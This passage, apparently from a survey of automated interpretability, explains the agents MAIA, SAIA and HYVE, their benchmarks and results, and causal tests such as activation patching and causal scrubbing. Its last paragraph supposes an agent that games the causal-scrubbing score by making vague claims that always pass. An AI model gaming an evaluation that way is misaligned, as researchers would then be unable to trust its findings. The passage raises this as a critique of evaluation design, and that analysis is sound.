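    images, titles = tools.edit_images(prompts, edits)
    activations, highlighted = system.neuron(images)
    notes = tools.describe_images(highlighted, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, highlighted, titles, notes)
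```

The editing function returns each original image with its edited version, so the program produces two matched pairs. Comparing the images within a pair shows whether the bowtie affects the neuron's response, and comparing the two originals shows whether the wearer does. The highlighted regions provide another check, since a neuron that is most active on the dog's face probably isn't responding to the bowtie.

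Generated images can also separate things that almost always occur together in photographs. In another experiment, MAIA added antelope horns to a horse. Real photographs hardly ever include a horse with horns, so searching them could not show whether a neuron responds to the horns or to the rest of the antelope.

The `describe_images` function passes the highlighted regions to a new instance of GPT-4V that has no information about the earlier experiments. A related function uses a new instance to describe what a group of images has in common. Both are meant to limit confirmation bias, since a model whose earlier experiments suggested bowties may report bowties that aren't there. But MAIA decides when to use these functions, so it may never use them to check a wrong hypothesis it is confident in. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that it used them when earlier hypotheses had failed or the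 images were complicated.

### Comparing labels on new images

The researchers ran MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision models: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, which learned from unlabeled images; and CLIP's image encoder, which learned to match pictures with captions. They compared MAIA's labels with one-shot labels from MILAN and with labels from eight interpretability researchers, who used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the neurons. These eight needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, and as many as 39 for the hardest ones.

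To compare the labels, GPT-4 writes seven prompts for each one describing images that should activate the neuron, and seven describing unrelated images. For the label "intricate masks", the first group might include a Venetian mask and the second a red bus. The three labels together give 42 prompts. A second instance of GPT-4 then picks the seven prompts that best fit each label and the seven that fit it least. In the published version by Rott Shaham and colleagues, DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator, creates the chosen images, and the label's score is the neuron's average activation on each group. A good label should have a high average for images that fit and a low one for those that don't.

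On average, MAIA's labels beat MILAN's in all three models, but the preprint's results by layer show that nearly all of the advantage comes from late layers. Each cell in the table gives the average for images that fit the label, then the average for neutral images.

| Layer | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, early | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
| ResNet-152, late | 5.41 / 2.04 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 7.89 / 1.99 |
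| DINO, early | 0.63 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.55 / 0.89 |
| DINO, late | 3.50 / −1.15 | 6.31 / −0.81 | 8.64 / −1.06 |
| CLIP, early | 1.92 / 2.16 | 2.10 / 2.07 | 1.65 / 2.15 |
| CLIP, late | 3.56 / 1.30 | 4.90 / 1.39 | 4.92 / 1.29 |

In these early layers, no method's labels predicted the neurons' activations well. Images that matched the experts' labels even activated the neurons slightly less than the neutral images did. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, which are hard to name and to request from an image generator.

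A high score does not show that a label is complete, because every test image comes from one of the three labels being compared. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and to dogs. If one label mentions both and another mentions only trains, the pool will contain dogs, and GPT-4 may pick a dog as a poor fit for the second label. The dog activates the neuron, which raises that label's neutral average and reveals the omission. But if all three labels mention only trains, the pool will contain no dogs except by accident, and the scores will not reveal the omission. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly distinguishes between labelling procedures, and only if those procedures suggest relevant images.

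The method can also penalize overly broad labels too little. If a neuron responds only to dogs, the prompts that best fit the label "animals" may include several dog prompts that came from a competing label. The neutral images don't help distinguish the two labels, because an image such as a red bus fits both "dogs" and "animals" poorly.

### Synthetic neurons with known answers

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic vision neurons so they could check labels against known answers, much as FIND does with functions. Each one combines Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a phrase, with SAM, a model that traces their outlines. A synthetic neuron for stripes returns the image with any stripes highlighted, and its activation is Grounding DINO's confidence that stripes are present. Some neurons are polysemantic and respond to either of two concepts, such as fire or fur. Others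 respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog only when there is a leash.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the true concept and two labels, and chose the label closer to the concept. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of trials, the human experts' label to MILAN's in 83%, and MAIA's label to the experts' in 53%.

The paper reports a margin of error of a tenth of a percentage point for the last figure, which is far too small for a sample of this size. The experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, or about 21, and ten workers judged each pair. Those roughly 210 judgments would give a margin of about seven percentage points even if they were all independent. The result is compatible with MAIA being somewhat better or somewhat worse than the experts.

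These percentages also don't measure how often a label was right, because a worker has to choose one even if both are wrong. In the paper's example, the true concept is "tail" and the choices are "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is clearly closer, but it would still be too narrow for a neuron that also responds to lizard tails.

The synthetic neurons are also easier to interpret than many real ones, because each of their concepts has a name that Grounding DINO recognises. They can't reproduce the behaviour of real neurons that detect edges, or of those that respond to the spoke-like pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels.

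### What each tool contributes

Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested versions of MAIA with some tools removed or replaced, using the neurons that the human experts had labelled. On average, MAIA did worse with only exemplars or only generated images than with both. The table, calculated from the figures in the paper's appendix, shows how much higher the average activation was for images that fit the label than for neutral ones.

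| Model | Real images only | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.85 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
| CLIP | 0.44 | 1.87 | 2.44 |

Generated images made the biggest difference for CLIP. Switching to DALL-E 3 helped with ResNet-152 and CLIP but not with DINO. The MAIA paper concludes that the quality of MAIA's tools may limit it more than its ability to use them does. But if DALL-E 3 also generated the evaluation images, as the published description suggests, some of the gain may have come from MAIA learning what activates a neuron in DALL-E 3's style of picture and then being evaluated on pictures in the same style.

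### Finding neurons that ignore the background

A good description of a neuron should help someone improve the model. To test this, the researchers trained ResNet-18, a small classifier, to recognise Labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds in Spawrious, a dataset of artificial images. In the training images, each breed tends to appear against a particular background, such as snow or jungle. A classifier can therefore do well in training by recognising the background, but it will then fail on the test images, where the pairings differ.

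The last layer of the classifier has 512 neurons. Rott Shaham and colleagues first narrowed these down to 50 with an L1 penalty, a standard way to make a model use fewer inputs:

$$\min_w \; L(w) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $L$ measures the classifier's errors and $w_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer neurons in use. MAIA then examined each of the 50 neurons. It often generated images of all four breeds in different settings, and if a neuron's exemplars shared a background, it tested whether the background caused the activation. The researchers prompted it to reject a neuron when in doubt. MAIA kept 22 neurons, and the researchers trained a new classifier on those, still using the biased data.

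| Neurons used | How they were chosen | Balanced data used? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Original model | no | 0.731 |
| 50 | L1 penalty | no | 0.779 |
| 22 | Random choice from the 50 | no | 0.705 |
| 22 | L1 penalty | no | 0.757 |
| 22 | MAIA | no | 0.837 |
| 147 | L1 penalty | yes | 0.830 |
| 22 | L1 penalty | yes | 0.865 |

A random set of 22 neurons did worse than the original model, so using fewer neurons does not explain the improvement. MAIA's selection closed about three-quarters of the gap between the penalty's results on biased data and on balanced data. However, the balanced sets contained only 320 images each, and anyone who can collect that many with evenly mixed backgrounds would do slightly better without an agent.

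The task also suited MAIA in two ways. First, MAIA had a good idea of where to look. Its prompt listed the four breeds and the five settings and defined a neuron as spurious if it depended on anything other than the dog, though it didn't include which breed went with which background. Second, MAIA drew its test images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and version 1.4 had generated the dataset, so its images probably resembled the classifier's training data more closely than they would have if the classifier had been trained on photographs.

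### Where MAIA goes wrong

The image tools do not always follow instructions. Stable Diffusion often attaches a property to the wrong object. InstructPix2Pix has trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and with changes defined by where things are in the picture. MAIA is instructed to ask for a plain shirt in place of the bowtie, because the editor handles removal requests poorly. If the bowtie stays in the picture anyway, the neuron will remain active, and MAIA may wrongly conclude that the bowtie doesn't matter.

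MAIA also shows confirmation bias. In one run, it generated an underwater image that activated the neuron more strongly than any exemplar. It then stopped and gave a label that fitted that one image, without testing anything more general. MAIA's prompt may encourage this by instructing it to update its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than in earlier experiments. An agent that followed this literally would not revise its hypotheses when an image failed to activate the neuron.

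Drawing conclusions from too few images is a related fault. The same prompt produces a different picture each time, so with only one image of a pet and one of a child, a difference in activation may come from the pose or the background. Generating several images per prompt and averaging the activations would reduce this problem but take more computation. Because of these faults, Rott Shaham and colleagues say that people still need to supervise MAIA. They also warn that a model may have problems even if MAIA finds none.

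### An agent that checks its own conclusion

MAIA stops when it is confident. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that must pass a test before it stops. SAIA is built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has much the same tools as MAIA. It studies a model's final scores rather than a neuron inside the model, and looks for attributes that affect the score for an object. For example, a vase detector might give higher scores to vases with flowers in them.

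When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes ten prompts for images that should get high scores and ten for images that should get low ones. All twenty images show the object, but only the first ten have the attribute. If the average scores of the two groups are too close together, SAIA gets the images and scores back, along with ten high-scoring photographs, and begins another round. SAIA's prompt presents the failed hypothesis as a proposal from a fellow scientist. This wording might make SAIA more likely to abandon the hypothesis, though the paper does not test this.

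In one run, SAIA concluded that a model recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. But among the new images, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, whether or not the setting was a classroom. This gave SAIA a better hypothesis for the next round. SAIA can take up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models that they had built to rely on particular attributes, covering 18 types of reliance such as colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector $O$ with a second model that checks for the attribute:

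$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a low random score} & \text{if the object is absent} \\ O(x) & \text{if the object and the attribute are present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if only the object is present} \end{cases}$$

The higher $\alpha$ is, the more the model relies on the attribute. A bus detector that relies on the colour red with $\alpha = 0.9$ gives a blue bus a tenth of its normal score.

SAIA's explanations predicted the models' scores on new images better than those from three baselines: a one-shot method in the style of MILAN, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and backbone as SAIA, and the best of ten such agents. SAIA's explanations also generally improved from one round to the next. This measure favours SAIA, whose stopping test is nearly the same. But the best-of-ten baseline also used the measure to choose its winner, so SAIA's advantage seems to come from learning from failed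 tests and not just from having more attempts.

SAIA had a smaller advantage when explanations were compared with the true answers. GPT-4 read the model's true reliance and two explanations, one from SAIA and one from a baseline, and chose the explanation closer in meaning to the true reliance. For models with strong reliance, it chose SAIA's explanation in 59% to 62% of trials, depending on the baseline, where 50% would mean no difference.

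Self-checking helped most when a model relied on two attributes together. Li and colleagues built five models that needed both attributes, such as a detector for benches that are wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of them, and the MAIA-style agent never did. They built another five in which either attribute was enough. SAIA found both in only one of these, and the other agent again never did. For the bench detector in this second group, SAIA answered traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. When either attribute is enough, a metal bench on a beach and a wooden bench in a kitchen both score highly, so it is hard to isolate one cause. An agent may also stop looking after it finds one of the two.

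Li and colleagues also sabotaged the image generator by replacing half of SAIA's prompts with blank ones. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials and either changed its approach or ignored the unrelated images. In another test, the model under study responded more strongly to ties worn by men, and the researchers controlled how often a request for "a person" produced a man. SAIA found this gender bias every time, but it took more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. If every person in a tie is a man, no image shows how the model responds to a woman wearing one. Even the unaltered generator almost always drew a man when SAIA asked for a person wearing a tie.

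SAIA did less well on unusual reliances, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly to ties worn by women. According to the paper, the backbone's expectations may limit the hypotheses it considers. More rounds of self-checking improved these results too.

In models that people use, SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues checked five such findings on real photographs with and without the attribute. The average score for pedestrians was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one, a bigger difference than in the generated images. CLIP's scores barely differed for teachers (0.25 with the attribute and 0.23 without) or wine glasses (0.21 and 0.20). The paper describes these results as strong support, but it lists only averages, so it is hard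 to tell whether differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are meaningful. The photographs also aren't matched pairs. Pedestrians on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera than other pedestrians, which would make them easier to detect even if the crosswalk itself had no effect.

### Cost and newer uses

A full ten-round run of SAIA costs about $3, so examining a million features would cost about $3 million, compared with about $200 for Paulo and colleagues' one-shot labels. Using cheaper models can reduce the cost, and OpenMAIA (2025) is a version of MAIA that runs on open models.

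Another way is to examine fewer components. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao et al., 2026) builds image and text classifiers that predict from a small set of SAE features. It first selects the few dozen features that a task needs. A MAIA-style agent then names only those, using generated or edited images to check, for example, whether a feature responds to colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues still recommend that a person review the names, which is practical for a few dozen features but not for thousands. A reviewer may also notice a problem that naming alone can't reveal, such as a dog classifier that relies on a correctly named snow feature.

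## Testing circuit components by intervention

Most of the tests described so far change a network's input and measure how one component responds. Huang and colleagues point out that such tests can show that a component encodes information about years or dogs, but not that the network uses it to produce its answer. Suppose a neuron's activation perfectly tracks the year in "The year after 2023 is". If no later layer uses that neuron's activation, the label "years" will pass every input test, but changing the activation will leave the answer at 2024.

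The inputs that activate a component can also differ from its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying the feature makes the model write about war. Both observations make sense because the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a label based on only one of them would be misleading.

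In the paper's test, a language model read a feature's label and three sets of texts, and had to pick the set that the model under study had written with that feature amplified. For one group of Gemma 2 features, it chose correctly 49% of the time using labels based on exemplars, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based on the feature's effect on the output raised this to 55% and 57% for two versions of the method. Exemplar-based labels were usually better at predicting which inputs activate a feature, and combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

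The main thing to explain about a circuit is its effect on the output. To find out what each component contributes, a researcher or an agent has to change something inside the network while it runs.

### Ablation, patching and the logit lens

Ablation overwrites a component's output and measures how much worse the network does. Let $M(x)$ be the network's output on input $x$, and let $M_{a \leftarrow v}(x)$ be its output when component $a$ has the fixed value $v$. If $s$ is a score such as accuracy, the effect is

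$$\Delta = s\big(M(x)\big) - s\big(M_{a \leftarrow v}(x)\big)$$

In zero ablation, $v$ is zero. In mean ablation, it is the component's average output over a dataset, and in resampling ablation, it is the component's output on a different input chosen at random. Later layers may never normally receive a value of zero, so a drop in accuracy can come from the unusual value rather than the missing information. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, suggests zero ablation only when no suitable pair of prompts is available.

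When there is such a pair of prompts, activation patching gives a more precise test. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The network runs once on each prompt, then again on the corrupted prompt with one component's output copied from the clean run. A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and the usual measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The values below are invented.

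| Run | Prompt | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The Eiffel Tower is in | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Corrupted | The Colosseum is in | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Patched | The Colosseum is in | 13 | 11 | 2 |

The patching effect is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = 0.75$$

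An effect of 1 means that copying this component alone restores the clean answer, and 0 means that copying it makes no difference. A high score can be misleading. A patch that damaged the network so badly that "Paris" and "Rome" had equal logits would still have an effect of 0.5, because the difference between the logits would be zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend also checking the two answers separately.

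The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates components that deal with the landmark, while using an Italian version of the sentence locates components that deal with language. The experiment can't detect components that do the same thing for both prompts, such as recognising that the next word should be a place.

The direction of the patch matters too. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. If the network needs two attention heads to supply the landmark, restoring one at a time makes both look useless, because neither is sufficient alone. Corrupting one at a time is just as misleading when either head can supply the landmark without the other. This happens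 in real networks, where backup heads become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

An interchange intervention is a patch with a prediction attached, like the swaps of years in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues define it for a base input $b$, a source input $s$ and a function $\tau$ that reads off the answer:

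$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big), \qquad z = a(s)$$

Here $z$ is the component's value on the source input. The patched network has to give the answer for the source input, not just a different answer, since damage could also change the answer.

The logit lens, by contrast, involves no intervention. It takes an internal vector $v$ and applies the network's own final step to it:

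$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

Here LayerNorm rescales the vector and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last internal state into logits. The highest entries of $w$ correspond to the tokens that $v$ would promote if the network converted it directly into logits. This takes only one matrix multiplication, but it can't show whether the network depends on $v$.

### How HYVE explains a component

The agent HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) uses these tools. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) give it an already located circuit and a few example inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. HYVE works through the circuit one component at a time.

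In one published run, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the backbone, the network reported what fraction of the tokens so far were the letter x. For the sequence c, x, a, its outputs were 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The circuit had two components, an MLP layer and an attention head. (An MLP layer is a block of neurons that processes each token position separately.)

HYVE began with the MLP layer and wrote an observation plan stating what to measure and what pattern to expect. It then wrote and ran Python code that recorded the layer's output for different letters. The outputs for x differed from those for other letters by about 2.65, while the outputs for the other letters differed from one another by at most 0.07. HYVE hypothesized that the layer detects whether each token is an x.

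HYVE then proposed a validation plan, which has to include an intervention. The plan was to give an x token the layer's output for a different letter, and then do the reverse. If the hypothesis was right, the network should count each token as if it were the other. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, so HYVE accepted the hypothesis.

According to the paper, each validation plan specifies the result that would support or refute the hypothesis. But the published prompt for the plan requires only the result expected if the hypothesis is correct. The criteria for refutation appear in a later prompt, which instructs the agent to reject the hypothesis if the effect is absent, reversed or inconsistent, and to prefer rejection if the result is ambiguous. An agent could therefore see the result before committing to what would count against its hypothesis.

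If HYVE rejects a hypothesis, it records which claim the evidence contradicts and proposes a new hypothesis. It runs at most three rounds per component, with up to five attempts to run code in each stage. If no hypothesis has survived by then, HYVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. After it has examined every component, it gives each one a role from a fixed list, writes a sentence about what each one does, and describes the task of the whole circuit. HYVE receives the list only at this point, so the list can't shape its hypotheses.

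The attention head in the same circuit shows how an intervention can be too weak to test a claim. The head attends equally to all the tokens so far and averages the MLP layer's signals. According to one of HYVE's descriptions, it attends mainly to the x's. This can't be quite right, because if the head attended only to x's, the average would be 1 as soon as one x had appeared. One validation plan was to replace the head's output with the mean and check whether the fraction changed. That would show that the head matters, but not which tokens it attends to, which the attention pattern would have shown directly.

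### A benchmark with known roles

Khan and colleagues could mark that description as only partly right because they knew what the head was supposed to do. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 circuits with 163 components, for tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. Each circuit began as a short program in RASP, a language for operations that a transformer can carry out. The Tracr compiler turned the programs into transformers, which were then retrained for an earlier benchmark, InterpBench, to make their weights look more natural while each component kept its job. Khan and colleagues traced every component back to its line in the program and recorded its role.

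| Role | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP layer | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP layer | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects whether a token has some property | MLP layer | 15 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

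The roles are unevenly distributed, so an agent that always answered "mapper" would be right for 72 of the 163 components, or 44%. HYVE can do better without any experiments because it has access to each component's type. Calling every MLP layer a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163, or 64%.

The researchers left out InterpBench's two versions of a famous circuit from GPT-2 small because a language model might have memorized the published explanation. Tal Haklay and colleagues had found this problem with a similar agent.

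### Results for four backbones

Role accuracy is the share of components that get the right role, and code success is the share of attempts that ran without an error. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the written descriptions of components and tasks, and the paper uses the lower of the two scores. These scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample.

| Backbone | Role accuracy | Component descriptions | Task accuracy | Code success |
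|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The role accuracies are modest compared with the 64% that an agent could get from component types alone. Qwen's 67% is hardly better, and its written descriptions were usually wrong. The other three backbones also differ little relative to the standard error, which is about three percentage points for 163 components. The backbones differ more clearly in their description scores, but even the best earned only 59% of the available marks. The full benchmark cost about $34 with Gemini, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $148 with Claude.

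All three leading models were good at forming hypotheses that fitted their observations. On a sample of 17 components, each averaged 1.94 out of 2 for this, compared with 1.41 for Qwen. Their plans for validating the hypotheses differed more. Two people rated these plans on the same scale, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The raters often disagreed about individual plans, so these scores are less reliable than the others.

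GPT-5.4's explanations were nevertheless worse than Gemini's and Claude's. Khan and colleagues attribute this to its code, which failed almost half the time. Typical errors across the backbones included mixing up the dimensions of an array, calling helper functions incorrectly and not saving the result under the required name. Because HYVE is supposed to reject a hypothesis when the evidence is unclear, a crash could lead it to reject a correct one. Of the three leading models, GPT-5.4 left the most components without an accepted hypothesis.

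Failed validation can't be the whole explanation, though. If each attempt had an independent 52% chance of running, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. GPT-5.4's failures may have been concentrated in the harder experiments, or its working code may not have tested what the plan described. GPT-5.4 was also behind in a version of HYVE without the validation stage.

### Removing a stage

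Khan and colleagues reran the benchmark without the observation stage, and then without validation, so that the first hypothesis went straight into the final explanation.

| Backbone | Task accuracy: full HYVE | No observation | No validation | Component descriptions: full HYVE | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
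| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Validation clearly helped Gemini and Claude, whose task accuracy fell by 14 and 10 percentage points without it. GPT-5.4 lost only three points, which is two or three circuits out of 84, and Qwen lost one. GPT-5.4 and Qwen also described components about as well without any causal test. Most of the spending on validation for these two backbones therefore improved accuracy very little.

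Without validation (last column), GPT-5.4's descriptions still scored six points below Claude's and eight below Gemini's, at least half of the gap in the full system. Faulty code may cause part of this remaining gap, since the observation stage also needs working code.

Khan and colleagues argue that validation is necessary even when it barely changes the score, because an untested hypothesis that happens to be right is still a guess about the mechanism. This is reasonable for a researcher studying an unfamiliar network, who has no known answers to check guesses against. It also means accuracy is a poor measure of how well an agent has tested its claims.

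### Correct answers without experiments

A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes the same problem easier to see. Khan and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 31 of the circuits, giving it the same information as HYVE but letting it decide how to proceed. Its task accuracy was 0.77, the same as HYVE's.

The researchers then read through Claude Code's work and found that it had run a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it observed the network's activity without intervening, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

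Many of the tasks are simple enough to solve from input-output examples alone. One network turns 2, 4, 6 into 6, 12, 18, and a few more examples of different lengths would show that it multiplies each number by the length of the sequence. HYVE can also rely on examples, because it is prompted to trust them over its findings about the components if the two conflict when it writes its final summary. Task accuracy therefore measures whether an agent understands what a network does, but is weak evidence that the agent has discovered how the network does it.

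Claude Code did worse than HYVE on component roles and descriptions, so scoring each component separately reveals some of the difference. But an agent can also guess a component's role, so a better evaluation would look at the agent's experiments. *CausaLab* (2026), an environment in which agents discover causal relationships by experiment, does part of this. At every step, agents must state their current hypothesis in a fixed format, including the causal links and equation they propose. A program converts each statement into a graph and compares it with the true one, which shows whether the agent's understanding improved as it gathered evidence.

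An agent that studies only a model's behaviour may be good enough for some purposes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that behavioural explanations are valuable if they predict what a model will do on new inputs. It also reports that current tools for looking inside models have not yet given interpretability agents a clear advantage.

### An arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

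The benchmark's networks are small, and their training discourages components outside the circuit from contributing to the answer. Circuits in ordinary language models are less cleanly separated from the rest of the network. Khan and colleagues tried HYVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, from prompts such as "12+30+5=". Siddarth Mamidanna and colleagues, including one of HYVE's authors, published the circuit in 2025, after the backbones' stated training cutoff.

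The paper's reference answers for ten components came from tests on 99 prompts that Llama answers correctly. Five attention heads carry the numbers $A$, $B$ and $C$ to the last token, where the model produces the answer. The researchers deliberately included four components that look important but are not needed.

| Component | Reference role | Llama's accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | Carries $A$ | 0.19 |
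| Layer 15, head 13 | Carries $B$ | 0.37 |
| Layer 15, head 3 | Carries $C$ | 0.75 |
| Layer 15, head 31 | Backup for $C$ | 0.98 |
| Layer 16, head 1 | Second backup for $C$ | No drop |
| Layer 20, MLP | Prepares information for the sum | 0.74 |
| Layer 29, MLP | Not needed | 1.00 |
| Layer 31, MLP | Not needed | 0.99 |
| Layer 26, head 3 | Not needed | 1.00 |
| Layer 28, head 18 | Not needed | 1.00 |

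Testing components one at a time would make the two backup heads look as unnecessary as the last four components, because the backups' function appears only when the main head for $C$ is missing. Removing the main head alone reduces accuracy to 0.75, removing the first backup as well reduces it to 0.41, and removing all three heads reduces it to 0.12.

The last four components are meant to mislead an agent that relies on the logit lens. The lens puts the correct answer among the top five tokens for the layer 31 MLP on 57% of prompts, more than for any other single MLP layer. But removing the layer loses only one of the 99 correct answers. The signal isn't specific to the answer either, since the layer's output promotes the three original numbers and the sums of pairs almost as strongly.

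Three people rated HYVE's descriptions, and the majority decided.

| Backbone | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude initially thought the second backup head was a main carrier of $C$. Removing the head alone had no effect, so Claude proposed instead that it was a backup. To test this, Claude removed the other two heads for $C$ and then this one, which caused a further large drop.

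Gemini often treated the logit lens and the position of a head's attention as evidence of a causal role. This is surprising, because Gemini was the backbone that had written the best descriptions on the benchmark. One possible reason is that this mistake rarely lowers benchmark scores, since nearly every component that HYVE examines there contributes to the answer. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but they show that success on the artificial circuits may not carry over to a real one.

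*SAEScientist-Bench* found a similar gap with SAE features. Across ten agent configurations and 20 tasks, agents came close to an expert baseline at finding features whose activations distinguish one concept from another. They were much further behind at finding features that steer the model's output.

### Causal scrubbing

HYVE's validation plans test only the parts of a hypothesis that the agent thinks to test, whereas causal scrubbing derives the test from the hypothesis itself. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published the method in 2022. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* defines a hypothesis as $h = (G, I, c)$, where $G$ is a graph of the network's actual computation, $I$ is a simpler graph that people can understand, and $c$ matches each node of $I$ to a node of $G$.

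In one example, a network receives three numbers and a true-or-false label. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks the second number, and component D outputs whether at least one check succeeded. Component C is supposed to be irrelevant.

Suppose the network is processing 5, 6, 7. If the hypothesis is right, A's output can come from the input 8, 0, 4 instead, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. B's output can't come from that input, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's output can come from any input.

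Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the hypothesis permits, working back from the output. For each component in the hypothesis, it chooses a random input that gives the same value in $I$, and does the same for the components that feed into it. Everything that the hypothesis leaves out gets its value from an unrelated input. If $f$ measures the network's performance on an input $d$ from the dataset $D$, a correct hypothesis should give

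$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{scrubbed}}(h, D) \approx \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}[f(d)]$$

The results can be expressed as the share of performance that survives:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of error, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the labels are shuffled.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. A hypothesis about three attention heads recovered 88% of the model's performance when it specified how two of them worked, 84% when it instead specified how the third worked, and 72% when it specified all three. Each added detail permits more replacements, which give the hypothesis more chances to fail. The test of the full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

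The researchers also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the same token earlier. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35%. They raised this to 86% by revising the account to let the heads compare three tokens instead of one and to include other routes for the information. The low score showed that the standard account was incomplete, which only removing the heads would not have done.

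### What an agent would have to specify

To use causal scrubbing, HYVE would have to turn its prose into a graph. For the network that counts x's, $I$ would contain a node for "this token is an x" at each position and a node for the fraction of x's so far. The agent would match each node of the first kind to the MLP layer's output at that position, and the fraction node to the attention head. It would also have to supply the dataset, the measure of performance and a program that computes every node of $I$ on every input. The algorithm could then choose the replacements without the agent designing an experiment.

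For example, the MLP layer's output for the letter c could come from any sequence with a letter other than x in that position. If the layer also passed on other information the network needed, such as which letter it was, this swap would lower performance.

This would still miss the mistake about where the head attends, because a hypothesis that treats the head as one node specifies only that it computes the fraction, not how. The agent could split the head into its attention pattern and the values it averages, then claim that the pattern depends only on position. Causal scrubbing would test this claim by taking the pattern from unrelated sequences. But the weaker claim that the pattern may also depend on the x's would pass too, because it permits fewer replacements. At the extreme, a hypothesis that everything matters permits no real replacements and always passes. An agent that tried only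 to maximise its score would therefore learn to make vague claims, so it needs a reason to prefer the most specific hypothesis that passes.

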